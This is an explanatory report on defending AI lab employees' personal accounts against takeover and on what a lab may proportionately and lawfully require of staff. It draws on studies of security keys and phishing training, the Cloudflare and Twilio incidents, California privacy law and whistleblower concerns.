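Security keys and passkeys have the best evidence of any protection for a personal account, while the evidence for phishing training is weak. Several other measures, such as limits on connected apps, make sense given how the attacks work, but nobody appears to have published tests of them. No protection stops every method of attack, so Lena also needs to know what to do after someone breaks into an account.

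### Google's study of login challenges

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, such as a code or a tap on the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) used Google's records from early 2018 to measure how often real attackers passed these challenges. The data cover 300,000 challenges to bots that try leaked or guessed passwords, 50,867 to phishers, and 453 to attackers who targeted 214 particular accounts.

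| Challenge | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two attacks |

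Any second factor stopped the bots, but targeted attackers got past almost a quarter of the text-message challenges. Prompts did better, perhaps because they show the location and type of the device logging in, while a text message contains only a code.

The gap between texts and prompts is smaller than it looks, though, because skipped challenges count as blocked in the study. Targeted attackers skipped 12% of the text messages and 43% of the prompts to try something else. Of the challenges they didn't skip, they passed about 27% of the text messages and 18% of the prompts.

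The backup email result supports the earlier point about linked accounts. Phishers got past 8% of backup email challenges, twice their rate for text messages, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some phishers had already broken into the backup account.

The figures for security keys come from very few cases. The margins of error are 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishing. There were only two targeted attacks, and a key that failed half the time would have had a one in four chance of stopping both. The better reason to trust keys is that they won't work on a fake site.

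The study is also old, and its rates for codes and prompts are probably too optimistic now because relay phishing has spread since 2018. It covers only logins, and an attacker who has copied a session token from Lena's browser may never face a login challenge.

### Cloudflare and Twilio

In July 2022, one group of attackers targeted the technology companies Cloudflare and Twilio with text messages that led to fake login pages. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that at least 76 of its employees received messages on personal and work phones within a minute, and that some employees' relatives received them too. The attackers had registered the fake site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, so Cloudflare's monitoring for lookalike addresses had not yet detected it.

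Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a phishing page. The page also asked for a one-time code, which the attackers could have relayed, but Cloudflare used security keys instead of codes. According to its logs, the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords and failed because they didn't have a key.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says that some employees entered their credentials on fake login pages, and that the attackers then used internal tools to reach the data of 209 customers. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio later gave all its employees security keys.

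The companies differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with helping. But the failed logins are strong evidence, since the attackers had everything they needed except the keys.

The Twilio breach also affected people who had never received a phishing message. Twilio delivered text messages for other companies, including some of the login codes that Okta's customers used. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers used Twilio breach to intercept Okta onetime passwords* (2022), the attackers used their access to intercept such codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* says the company moved its text messages to another provider. Even a careful user can lose a text code this way, but a security key avoids the problem because it has no code to intercept.

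### What has changed with passkeys?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) declined to endorse passkeys in 2025 because of problems with how services had implemented them. By April 2026 it had changed its mind, and its *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* recommends passkeys wherever a service offers them and two-step login elsewhere. The NCSC judges passkeys at least as secure as traditional second factors against every common attack on logins.

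The centre's technical paper warns about accounts that keep a weaker login alongside a passkey. According to Authsignal, a company that sells passkey software, the paper predicts that attackers will force more logins to fall back on a password and code. Lena's passkey therefore protects her much less if attackers can use a fake page to tell her that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password instead. She should remove the fallback where the service allows it.

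FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 people who help choose how staff log in at organisations with at least 500 employees. About 68% of the organisations had deployed passkeys or were rolling out or testing them, but at 57% of them most employees still logged in with a method that phishing can defeat.

Among the 945 organisations that had begun using passkeys, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. That is the share of organisations that noticed any drop, not the size of the drop. The FIDO Alliance survey had no comparison group, and the Alliance exists to promote passkeys. The survey is better evidence of how widely companies use passkeys than of how many takeovers passkeys prevent.

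### Does phishing training help?

The best test of training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten fake phishing emails that the hospital sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw either a training page to read or a training exercise with questions. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page.

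Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, under 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. In the trained groups, between 30% and 32% clicked on the holiday email.

A small reduction in clicks does little to protect an organisation when one click may be enough. If an attacker emails ten people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, that falls to 58%. With 60 targets, it falls only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

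More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who started one but didn't finish. This may be because more careful people finish exercises, though Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished reading a static page. The hospital also required yearly security training, but employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

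Other studies give similar or worse results:

- Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect on clicking or reporting among 12,511 people at a US financial technology company.
- *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) split participants into two halves and showed training to only one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times.
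- Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees and estimated that clicking on one test email and seeing the training page made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next.

Hydari and colleagues think people may become bolder when a click has no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how to report a suspicious email or how such emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts.

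A lab may therefore get more from teaching people to report messages than from trying to stop every click. Rozema and Davis found that someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of campaigns, though training didn't improve that rate. Cloudflare received its first reports within about a minute. It encourages staff to report anything odd, even though more than 90% of reports are harmless. It didn't reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords.

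Reporting has less value against a message sent to one person's private inbox. If Lena is the only target, no colleague can warn her.

### Protections with less evidence

The remaining protections limit what attackers can steal or what they can do with what they steal. No public trial appears to have measured how many takeovers any of these protections prevents, so the case for them is based on how they work.

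**Google's Advanced Protection Program** is a free setting for people attackers are likely to target. It requires a passkey or security key to log in on a new device, blocks most outside apps from reading Gmail and Drive, and checks downloads more strictly. It also makes account recovery slower and harder, which hinders impostors but can leave the real owner waiting for days. It would protect Lena's Google account but not her X, Signal or GitHub accounts. She would also have to check whether her AI assistant could still read her drive.

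**Device-bound sessions** limit how long a stolen session token works on another device. The browser creates a secret key inside the computer's security chip, and the website regularly checks that the browser still has it. An infostealer can copy the token but not the key, so it can't pass the next check. Google has been adding this to Chrome, but each website has to support it too. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the staff member's computer and uses the browser on it. Relay phishing also still works, because the attacker makes the login and can tie the new session to their own device.

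**Separate work and private browser profiles** keep saved passwords, sessions and extensions apart. If Lena saves work passwords only in a work profile, they won't sync to her personal Google account. Okta probably lost a password through this kind of syncing. But malware on Lena's computer can usually read both profiles, so she can protect work passwords from an infected home computer only by keeping them off it.

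**Removing phone-number recovery** stops a SIM swap from opening the account. Google (2019) instead encouraged people to add a recovery number, because doing so blocked up to 99% of bulk phishing and 66% of targeted attacks. Both pieces of advice can be right, because a recovery number adds an obstacle for the attacker if the account has only a password, but gives them an easier way around a security key.

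Anyone who removes the phone number needs another way back in. A second security key, kept somewhere safe away from the first, is probably more reliable than printed backup codes. In Google's study, people with two-factor login passed only 48% of the challenges that asked for a backup code, compared with 82% for text messages, possibly because they didn't have the paper with them.

**Limits on connected apps** reduce the damage from a bad app or a hijacked assistant. Lena can give an app one folder instead of her whole drive, or let it read files but not change them. She can also remove its access when she has finished, so that an app she needs for a weekend doesn't stay connected for a year.

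### Which protection stops which attack?

The table assumes that Lena has removed weaker login methods wherever she has added a key. "Limits damage" means that the attacker still gets in but can reach less.

| Takeover method | Passkey or security key | No phone recovery | Device-bound session | Separate work profile | App limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused password | Stops | No | No | Limits damage | No |
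| Relay phishing | Stops | No | No | Limits damage | No |
| SIM swap | Stops, if phone recovery is off | Stops, if texts aren't the second factor | No | Limits damage | No |
| Infostealer copies a session token | No | No | Mostly stops | No | No |
| Attacker operates the infected computer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deceptive app permission | No | No | No | No | Stops or limits damage |
| Deceptive device-linking | No | No | No | No | No |
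| Owner gives away a recovery code | No | Stops, for codes sent by text | No | Limits damage | No |
| Deceived support desk | No | No | No | Limits damage | No |
| Flaw in the service itself | No | No | No | No | Limits damage |

A separate work profile limits damage only if the hijacked account is the one Lena's browser syncs passwords to. App limits reduce the damage from a flaw in the service if the service is an assistant. For example, if the OpenAI employee had connected Codex to only one small project, Hacktron could have reached less of the company's code.

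Security keys fully stop only a few of the methods in the table, but these include relay phishing and reused passwords, two of the easiest to try on a large scale. Someone with a key can still approve a hostile app, scan an attacker's QR code or run an infostealer. None of the five protections helps against linked devices, so the owner's own checks are the only defense.

An infected computer is the hardest to protect. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) tested two attacks on passkeys. The first corrupted the device that creates the keys, so that the attacker already knew them. The second changed the browser's list of trusted certificates so that it accepted a fake site as the real one. Both attacks worked but took substantial effort. An attacker with that much control over Lena's computer would find it easier to wait until she had logged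 in and then copy the session or use her browser.

### What should happen after a takeover?

Lena should call the lab's security team first, because one person can't do everything fast enough. The steps below are in order of urgency, but two people can split them, with Lena securing her accounts while someone else warns people.

1. **Contain the attack.** Lena should use a device the attacker doesn't control, and start with the phone number and email address that can reset the hijacked account. She then ends all sessions, changes the password, and removes any app, linked device or passkey that she doesn't recognise.
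2. **Warn people through another channel.** Colleagues need to know which account to distrust and from what time. If the attacker has posted in public, the lab or a colleague should say so from an account that is still safe, as the SEC did from its chair's account.
3. **Replace work credentials.** The security team should cancel and reissue every work password, key and token that the attacker could have reached, even without proof that the attacker found it.
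4. **Preserve evidence.** Lena should keep the original messages, login alerts and any suspicious files, and shouldn't wipe her computer until the security team has looked at it. She should also take screenshots during the first step, because removing a hostile app may remove the record of what it could do.
5. **Check for onward access.** The team should look for logins to other accounts, new permissions, unusual downloads, and messages that the attacker sent in Lena's name.

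The order within the first step matters because the accounts are linked. Suppose an attacker uses a SIM swap to get into Lena's private email and then her X account. She should first get her phone number back or remove it from her email, then secure the email, and only then turn to X. She will want to start with X because strangers can see the false posts there, but if she resets that password first, the attacker can request another reset link, read it in her email and be back within a minute. On her graph, the right order follows the arrows forward from the beginning.

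Cloudflare's response shows how quickly a prepared team can work.

| Minutes after the first reports | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cloudflare starts searching its logs, ending sessions and suspending accounts as it finds stolen logins |
| 2 | It confirms that company devices can't open the fake site |
| 8 | It warns all employees by chat and email |
| 36 | The hosting company takes the fake site down |
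| 47 | Cloudflare resets the stolen passwords |

It also scanned the three employees' devices, because the fake page could then download a program for controlling a computer remotely. None of the three had reached the download stage.

Cloudflare had an easier job than most because the attackers never got in and it controlled the accounts. A lab can't end the sessions on Lena's private email, so it would have to talk her through the steps, ideally from instructions prepared beforehand.

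Twilio's case shows why the last step shouldn't end too soon. Twilio learned of the breach on August 4 and last saw the attackers in its systems on August 9. By August 10 it had found about 125 affected customers. The total rose to 163 two weeks later and to 209 by the end of the investigation in October, so the first count had missed about 40% of the affected customers. Twilio also concluded that the same attackers had probably got in on June 29 by phoning an employee, more than a month before the breach it was investigating.

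The attacker may have acted before the first suspicious post that anyone noticed, so a lab should look at the weeks before a takeover as well as the days after it.

### Why can changing the password fail?

A new password stops someone who has only the old one. By the time Lena changes it, the attacker may have other ways in.

| What the attacker has | Why a new password may not help | What Lena should do |
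|---|---|---|
| A copied session token | The site may keep old sessions open | Sign out of every session |
| An approved app | The app doesn't use the password | Remove the app |
| A linked device | The device is already logged in | Remove the device |
| Their own passkey on the account | It works without the password | Delete any passkey she didn't create |
| Control of the recovery email or phone | They can reset the new password | Secure the recovery route first |
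| A rule that forwards her email | It runs without anyone logging in | Delete the rule |
| Malware on her computer | It can record the new password | Use a clean device |

Attackers already do some of this. In the Authy case they registered extra devices, which Twilio had to find and remove. According to Authsignal, the NCSC expects more attackers to add their own passkeys to hijacked accounts. The attacker can then keep signing in with a protection meant to keep strangers out, and Lena might not notice, because her own passkey still works.

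A forwarding rule is easy to miss for the same reason. If the rule forwards only messages containing the word "reset", Lena could otherwise secure her email and still lose her X account a month later.

### How should staff check an unusual request?

If someone has hijacked Lena's account, her colleagues can't tell from the account itself, so they have to contact her another way to check. This is worth doing when a message asks for money, a login code, unpublished work, a change to someone's access, or help with installing a program or linking a device. It is also worth doing when an ordinary request comes with unusual urgency or secrecy.

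A simple routine has five steps:

1. Stop, and don't open the link or reply with the information.
2. Find Lena's contact details somewhere other than the message, such as the staff directory or a number saved earlier.
3. Contact her through a channel that the attacker is unlikely to control as well.
4. Ask her what she requested, without telling her what the message said. An impostor who is guessing will struggle to answer, and so will a real Lena who never sent it.
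5. Tell the security team if she didn't send it or can't be reached, and don't act on the request in the meantime.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because an attacker who gets into one account may also be able to get into another that looks separate. Lena's private email can reset her X password, so it is a poor way to check a message from her X account, since whoever sent the message may control the email too.

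| Where the request came from | Poor check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's X account | Her private email | Work chat or a phone call |
| Her private email | A message on X or GitHub | Work chat or a phone call |
| A text from her number | A text back, or her private email | Work chat or in person |
| Work chat | Work email with the same login | A call to a number saved earlier |

A phone call helps because the colleague may recognise Lena's voice, but attackers can now imitate voices, so the colleague should call Lena rather than accept a call. After a SIM swap, even that call could reach the attacker, so for a very sensitive request it is safer to meet in person or use a work system that requires a security key.

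No public trial appears to have measured how much fraud such checks prevent, but Alex Engler discovered by asking around that someone was impersonating Lynne Parker. In Twilio's June breach, an employee gave credentials to someone on the phone. Hanging up and calling the IT department's usual number would probably have exposed the caller.

Staff will follow the call-back routine only if senior people never punish them for it. An attacker posing as an executive relies on junior employees being afraid to call back. Executives can help by expecting these calls and answering politely when the request was real.

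The check confirms who made a request but not whether that person should have what they asked for. If the real Lena asks to copy model weights to her laptop, she will pass the check, so a request like that still needs approval from a second person.

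## What is it proportionate for a lab to ask of its staff?

An attacker who hijacks an employee's private accounts could harm the lab, so the lab has a fair interest in how well the employee protects them. It can reasonably offer all staff free security keys and expert help, set strict rules for work accounts and devices, and attach a few conditions to the most sensitive jobs. Monitoring private accounts goes too far, and in California a lab can't legally ask for the passwords it would need.

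### A test in four parts

A lab can ask four questions about any measure it is considering:

1. Does it block a route that attackers have actually used?
2. Would something less intrusive work as well?
3. What does it cost staff in privacy and freedom?
4. Does the person's access justify that cost?

Chrome can copy work passwords to employees' private Google accounts. An attacker used one of these passwords at Cisco and probably another at Okta, so this is a real attack route. A lab could search each employee's Google account for work passwords, or it could block personal Google profiles on work laptops, as Okta did. The search would expose years of private email. With the block, employees would only have to check their private email on a phone. The block also works better, because it keeps the password from reaching the private account. The search therefore fails on the second question, however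 much access the employee has.

The fourth question matters when no less restrictive measure works as well. RAND's level 4 keeps phones away from the network that holds the weights, so a parent working there can't take a call from their child's school. That is reasonable to ask of a few dozen people who work beside that network, but not of the whole company.

The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, proposed a similar test for workplace monitoring in 2017. It told employers to consider whether monitoring was necessary, fair to employees, proportionate to the concern and transparent. A lab should add transparency to the four questions above, because staff can't challenge a measure they don't know about.

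### What can an employer legally ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's Labor Code covers many of their staff. Section 980, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, protects "personal social media", which it defines broadly to include text messages, email and online accounts in general. An employer may not require or request that an employee disclose a login for a personal account, open the account in the employer's presence or, except in some investigations, divulge what is in it. The employer also may not punish anyone for refusing an unlawful request.

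The table applies that wording to things a lab might want. A court could read the less obvious cases differently.

| What the lab asks | Does section 980 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "Please add a passkey to your private email" | Yes, since it is none of the three banned requests |
| "Give us your X password so that we can secure the account" | No |
| "Log in here so that we can check your settings" | No |
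| "Show us the private messages you sent about these files" | Only if they are relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking |
| "Give us the password to your work laptop" | Yes |

A well-meaning security team could break this law, because the section has no exception for helping someone secure an account. After an account takeover, the lab can tell Lena what to check but shouldn't ask to watch her do it. It would probably be safer to pay an outside firm that works for Lena and doesn't tell the lab what it sees.

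The exception for investigations is narrow. *California's New Social Media Password Protection Law* (2012) notes that it doesn't cover asking for passwords or watching someone log in. Google could therefore have asked Linwei Ding for relevant files from his private cloud account, but not for his login. An employer that suspects an employee is lying may have to go to court, as xAI did with Xuechen Li.

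SHRM's *State Laws Ban Access to Workers' Social Media Accounts* lists similar laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and other states, but they don't all protect the same accounts. Littler's *Making Sense of the Complex Patchwork*, written when Nevada's 2013 law was the newest, found that the laws in Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington seemed to protect only social media accounts, not email. Some of these laws may have changed since. According to J. J. Keller's *Social Media Privacy Laws by State*, Louisiana lets employers seek access to a device they have paid for even in part, so an employee there who accepts a subsidy for a private phone might give up some protection without realising it.

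Under European rules, an employer needs a legal ground for handling personal data. The Article 29 Working Party thought that an employee's consent would rarely count, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Consent can be valid if refusing has no bad consequences, so a lab can rely on it when offering free keys. If the lab makes a key a condition of a job, it needs another ground, usually its legitimate interest, which requires it to use the least intrusive method that works.

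Several of the group's examples apply directly to a lab:

- It considered recording the keystrokes or screens of people who work from home disproportionate.
- It accepted that a company might scan an employee's own device for malware, but not the parts that are obviously private, such as a photo folder.
- It preferred blocking a forbidden service to monitoring everyone in case they used it.
- It suggested that employers offer unmonitored Wi-Fi for private use. This would go well with RAND's ban on personal use of work devices.

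It also wrote that "screening of employees' social media profiles should not take place on a generalised basis", as quoted in Engadget's *EU tells companies to stop stalking their employees' Facebooks* (2017). But it thought an employer might check the LinkedIn pages of former staff who had agreed not to join a competitor, if the employer told them and had no less intrusive option. The opinion isn't binding. The group wrote it a year before the EU's current data protection law took effect, but with that law in mind.

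### Could control of private accounts silence staff?

AI lab staff sometimes want to warn the public about dangers that involve no lawbreaking. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

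California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives such people some protection. Any employee may report a violation of the law to the authorities. Staff who deal with the most serious safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), send monthly updates to whoever reported the problem.

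SB 53 leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law leaves out contractors and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only company large enough for the law to require an anonymous reporting channel. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still a proposal in August 2026, would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations.

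The objection to controlling private accounts is that staff need somewhere to talk that their employer can't see. An employee who wants to contact a regulator or a journalist won't do it on a work laptop. Work systems are also becoming less private, which makes private email and Signal more important to anyone with a complaint. Anthropic, for example, plans to log all critical development work once its models can automate AI research. The belief that a lab might read private messages would be enough to deter people, even if it never read one. The Article 29 Working Party warned that intrusive monitoring could stop employees from reporting wrongdoing even inside the company.

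Recent events give staff some reason to worry. OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). All three dispute this. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives their side. Mikita Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, after an IT error by the company, and reported it within minutes.

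Koch and the other two writers support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the dispute seems to be about work information rather than private accounts. But Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers warned their dismissal could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. Employees who already fear trouble for talking to the wrong people will not want their lab to see who they message.

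Fear hasn't stopped all lab staff from speaking publicly. In July 2026, a thousand workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a public letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). But signing with a thousand others is much safer than reporting your own manager, so the letter is weak evidence of how free a lone whistleblower feels.

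Security teams have two replies. The first is that a hijacked account also exposes whistleblowers. If an attacker links a device to Lena's Signal account, they can read her messages to a journalist and publish them. A security key on her email protects her from outsiders without letting the lab see what she writes. This reply is convincing, but it supports only measures that leave Lena in control of her accounts.

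A lab that monitored private accounts would mostly be watching honest people, because it would see only the accounts that employees disclose, and a thief can open a new one in minutes. Some insiders do steal through private accounts, as Ding did, but Google could have caught him from its own logs without seeing his account.

Labs also need staff to speak up about security. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the matter. Labs also rely on staff to admit when they have clicked a bad link or opened the wrong file. If Wang's account is accurate, colleagues may conclude it is safer to say nothing. Cloudflare set a better example by not reprimanding employees who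 fell for phishing.

### Comparing four approaches

The mildest approach is advice alone, such as the guide that OpenAI sent its staff in 2024. Advice doesn't intrude on their privacy, but many people ignore it. Twitter reported that only 2.3% of its active accounts used two-factor login in the second half of 2020, when it was optional. Lab staff are probably more careful than the average Twitter user, though nobody has published a figure for them.

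A lab can go further by offering free security keys and expert help that staff may decline. Politics provides the best precedents, because politicians also do sensitive work through private accounts. In 2016 Russian hackers phished the private Gmail account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published his emails shortly before the election. Campaigns then had trouble accepting free protection, because US law can treat a free service as a political donation. In 2019 the Federal Election Commission allowed a non-profit group, Defending Digital Campaigns, to give campaigns free or cheap security help.

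Governments have been slower to help with private accounts. Senator Ron Wyden revealed in 2018 that state-backed hackers had targeted the private email of senators and their aides, and that the Senate's security office believed it could spend public money only on official accounts and devices. Britain's NCSC now offers politicians and other likely targets two optional services. One warns them if the NCSC learns of an attack on a personal account, and the other blocks known malicious sites on their own devices. No published data appears to show what share of those offered help in either country accepted it.

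The third approach is to make protection mandatory. Facebook required journalists, human rights defenders and government officials to turn on two-factor login. Its parent company, Meta, said in December 2021 that more than 90% of people in early tests had done so within a month. The gap between that and Twitter's 2.3% is partly due to the different users, and Meta had also made the process easier. The requirement also locked some people out of Facebook in March 2022 because they had mistaken its warning emails for phishing. Facebook could enforce the rule because it ran the accounts, whereas a lab would have to take an employee's word that they had complied.

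The fourth approach is to monitor staff's private accounts. The US government did not do this even when vetting people for access to state secrets. A 2016 directive let investigators read applicants' public social media posts, but barred them from asking for passwords or making anyone log in to a private account. A lab would need a very good reason to go further.

| Approach | Blocks a known route? | Is there a gentler measure that works as well? | Cost to staff | Who should it apply to? |
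|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Yes, if people follow it | No | Almost none | Everyone, but it isn't enough |
| Free keys and optional help | Yes, for those who accept | No | About an hour | Everyone |
| Conditions on certain jobs | Yes | Often, through rules for work devices | Some freedom, and perhaps the job | People with the most dangerous access |
| Monitoring private accounts | Only on accounts the lab knows about | Yes, monitoring the lab's own systems | Very high, for friends and family too | Nobody |

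### Are free keys worth the money?

Suppose a lab gives each of its 3,000 employees two keys at $50 each. This costs 3,000 × 2 × $50 = $300,000. If the keys cut the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, they break even when such an incident would cost the lab $30 million:

break-even loss = cost ÷ reduction in chance = $300,000 ÷ 0.01 = $30 million

All these inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them.

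| Assumptions | Cost | Reduction in yearly chance | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | $300,000 | 1 point | $30 million |
| Keys work less well | $300,000 | 0.1 points | $300 million |
| Half the staff never use them | $300,000 | 0.5 points | $60 million |
| Add an hour of each person's time at $200 | $900,000 | 1 point | $90 million |
| The same, spread over five years of use | $180,000 a year | 1 point | $18 million |

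The employees' time costs twice as much as the keys, so the lab should spend money on making setup quick. If half the staff wouldn't use their keys, the benefit would halve, but the lab could send keys only to people who order them. That would halve the cost too and bring the break-even loss back to $30 million.

Cryptocurrency scams alone wouldn't justify the purchase. Even if a lab chose to repay the victims of a $700,000 scam, about the size of the largest one described earlier, lowering the yearly risk by one percentage point would save it only $7,000 a year on average. The case for buying depends on rarer and more expensive events, such as a false post that moves the share price or the theft of valuable research. A $30 million loss from such an event is easy to imagine at a company worth almost $1 trillion, since it is only about 0.003% of the company's value.

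The weak point is the reduction of one percentage point. Nobody has measured it, and it is possible only if the yearly chance is at least 1% to begin with.

The average also hides differences in how much each person's key reduces the risk. Suppose that 60 of the staff are server administrators, as in the earlier example, and that protecting them provides half of the reduction. Their keys cost $6,000 and break even at $1.2 million. Keys for the other 2,940 people cost $294,000 and break even at about $59 million. If money were short, the lab should start with the 60, but at these prices it can easily afford keys for everyone.

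Monitoring looks far worse under the same method. Suppose it costs $500 per employee a year, or $1.5 million in total, and 1% of staff leave because of it. If replacing each of those 30 people costs $500,000, the total rises to $16.5 million. Even if monitoring reduced the risk by as much as the keys did, an incident would have to cost $1.65 billion for the lab to break even.

### What should each group of staff do?

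Some people's accounts can do more harm than others', so the lab should divide its measures into three tiers. The second and third tiers include all the measures in the first, and someone like a chief scientist may belong to both the second and the third.

| Tier | What the lab requires | What the lab offers |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | A security key for work accounts; no work passwords in private accounts; only lab-approved apps and AI assistants connected to work data; a prompt report if a takeover could affect the lab | Two free keys for private use; help from an outside firm; written recovery steps |
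| Public figures | Nothing more on their private accounts | A yearly check of settings and connected apps; searches for impostors; help in reaching X quickly after a hijacking |
| People with access to weights or administrative systems | Sensitive work only on devices the lab manages; a second person's approval for dangerous actions; written confirmation that their main private email has a key and no phone recovery | Help for their household; a comparable job if they decline the conditions |

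Almost all the requirements for ordinary staff concern work accounts and data. They would have closed the routes that attackers used at Cisco and Okta and left Lena's private accounts alone. The one exception is the duty to report a takeover of a personal account, which is reasonable only if the lab doesn't punish people for it and doesn't ask what was in the messages.

Fraudsters and impostors target staff who are public figures because of their names, regardless of their access at work. The lab has good reason to offer these staff help but only a weak reason to require them to accept it, since the most common harm is an embarrassing post that the company can deny. Prominent researchers also have more to lose than most if their employer interferes with their X accounts. When the lab searches for impostors, it should look for fake profiles in the researcher's name and ignore what the researcher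 posts on the real one.

The written confirmation is the only condition that concerns anyone's private life, and the arguments for and against it are nearly balanced. If administrators do all their sensitive work on managed devices, an attacker can no longer use their private email to reach the weights. A spy could still search it for ways to put pressure on them, though no such case is publicly known at a frontier lab. The condition is acceptable because it takes about an hour to meet and the lab learns only a yes or no. The lab can't check the answer, since California law bars it from asking to see the account, so the safety of the weights must not depend on it.

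The lab should also put limits on itself. The outside firm should tell the lab only how many people it has helped, not who they are or whom they write to. Staff should have a say in the rules before they take effect, as the Article 29 Working Party recommended for monitoring policies. The extra conditions on an administrator should end the day they move to a job without access to the weights.
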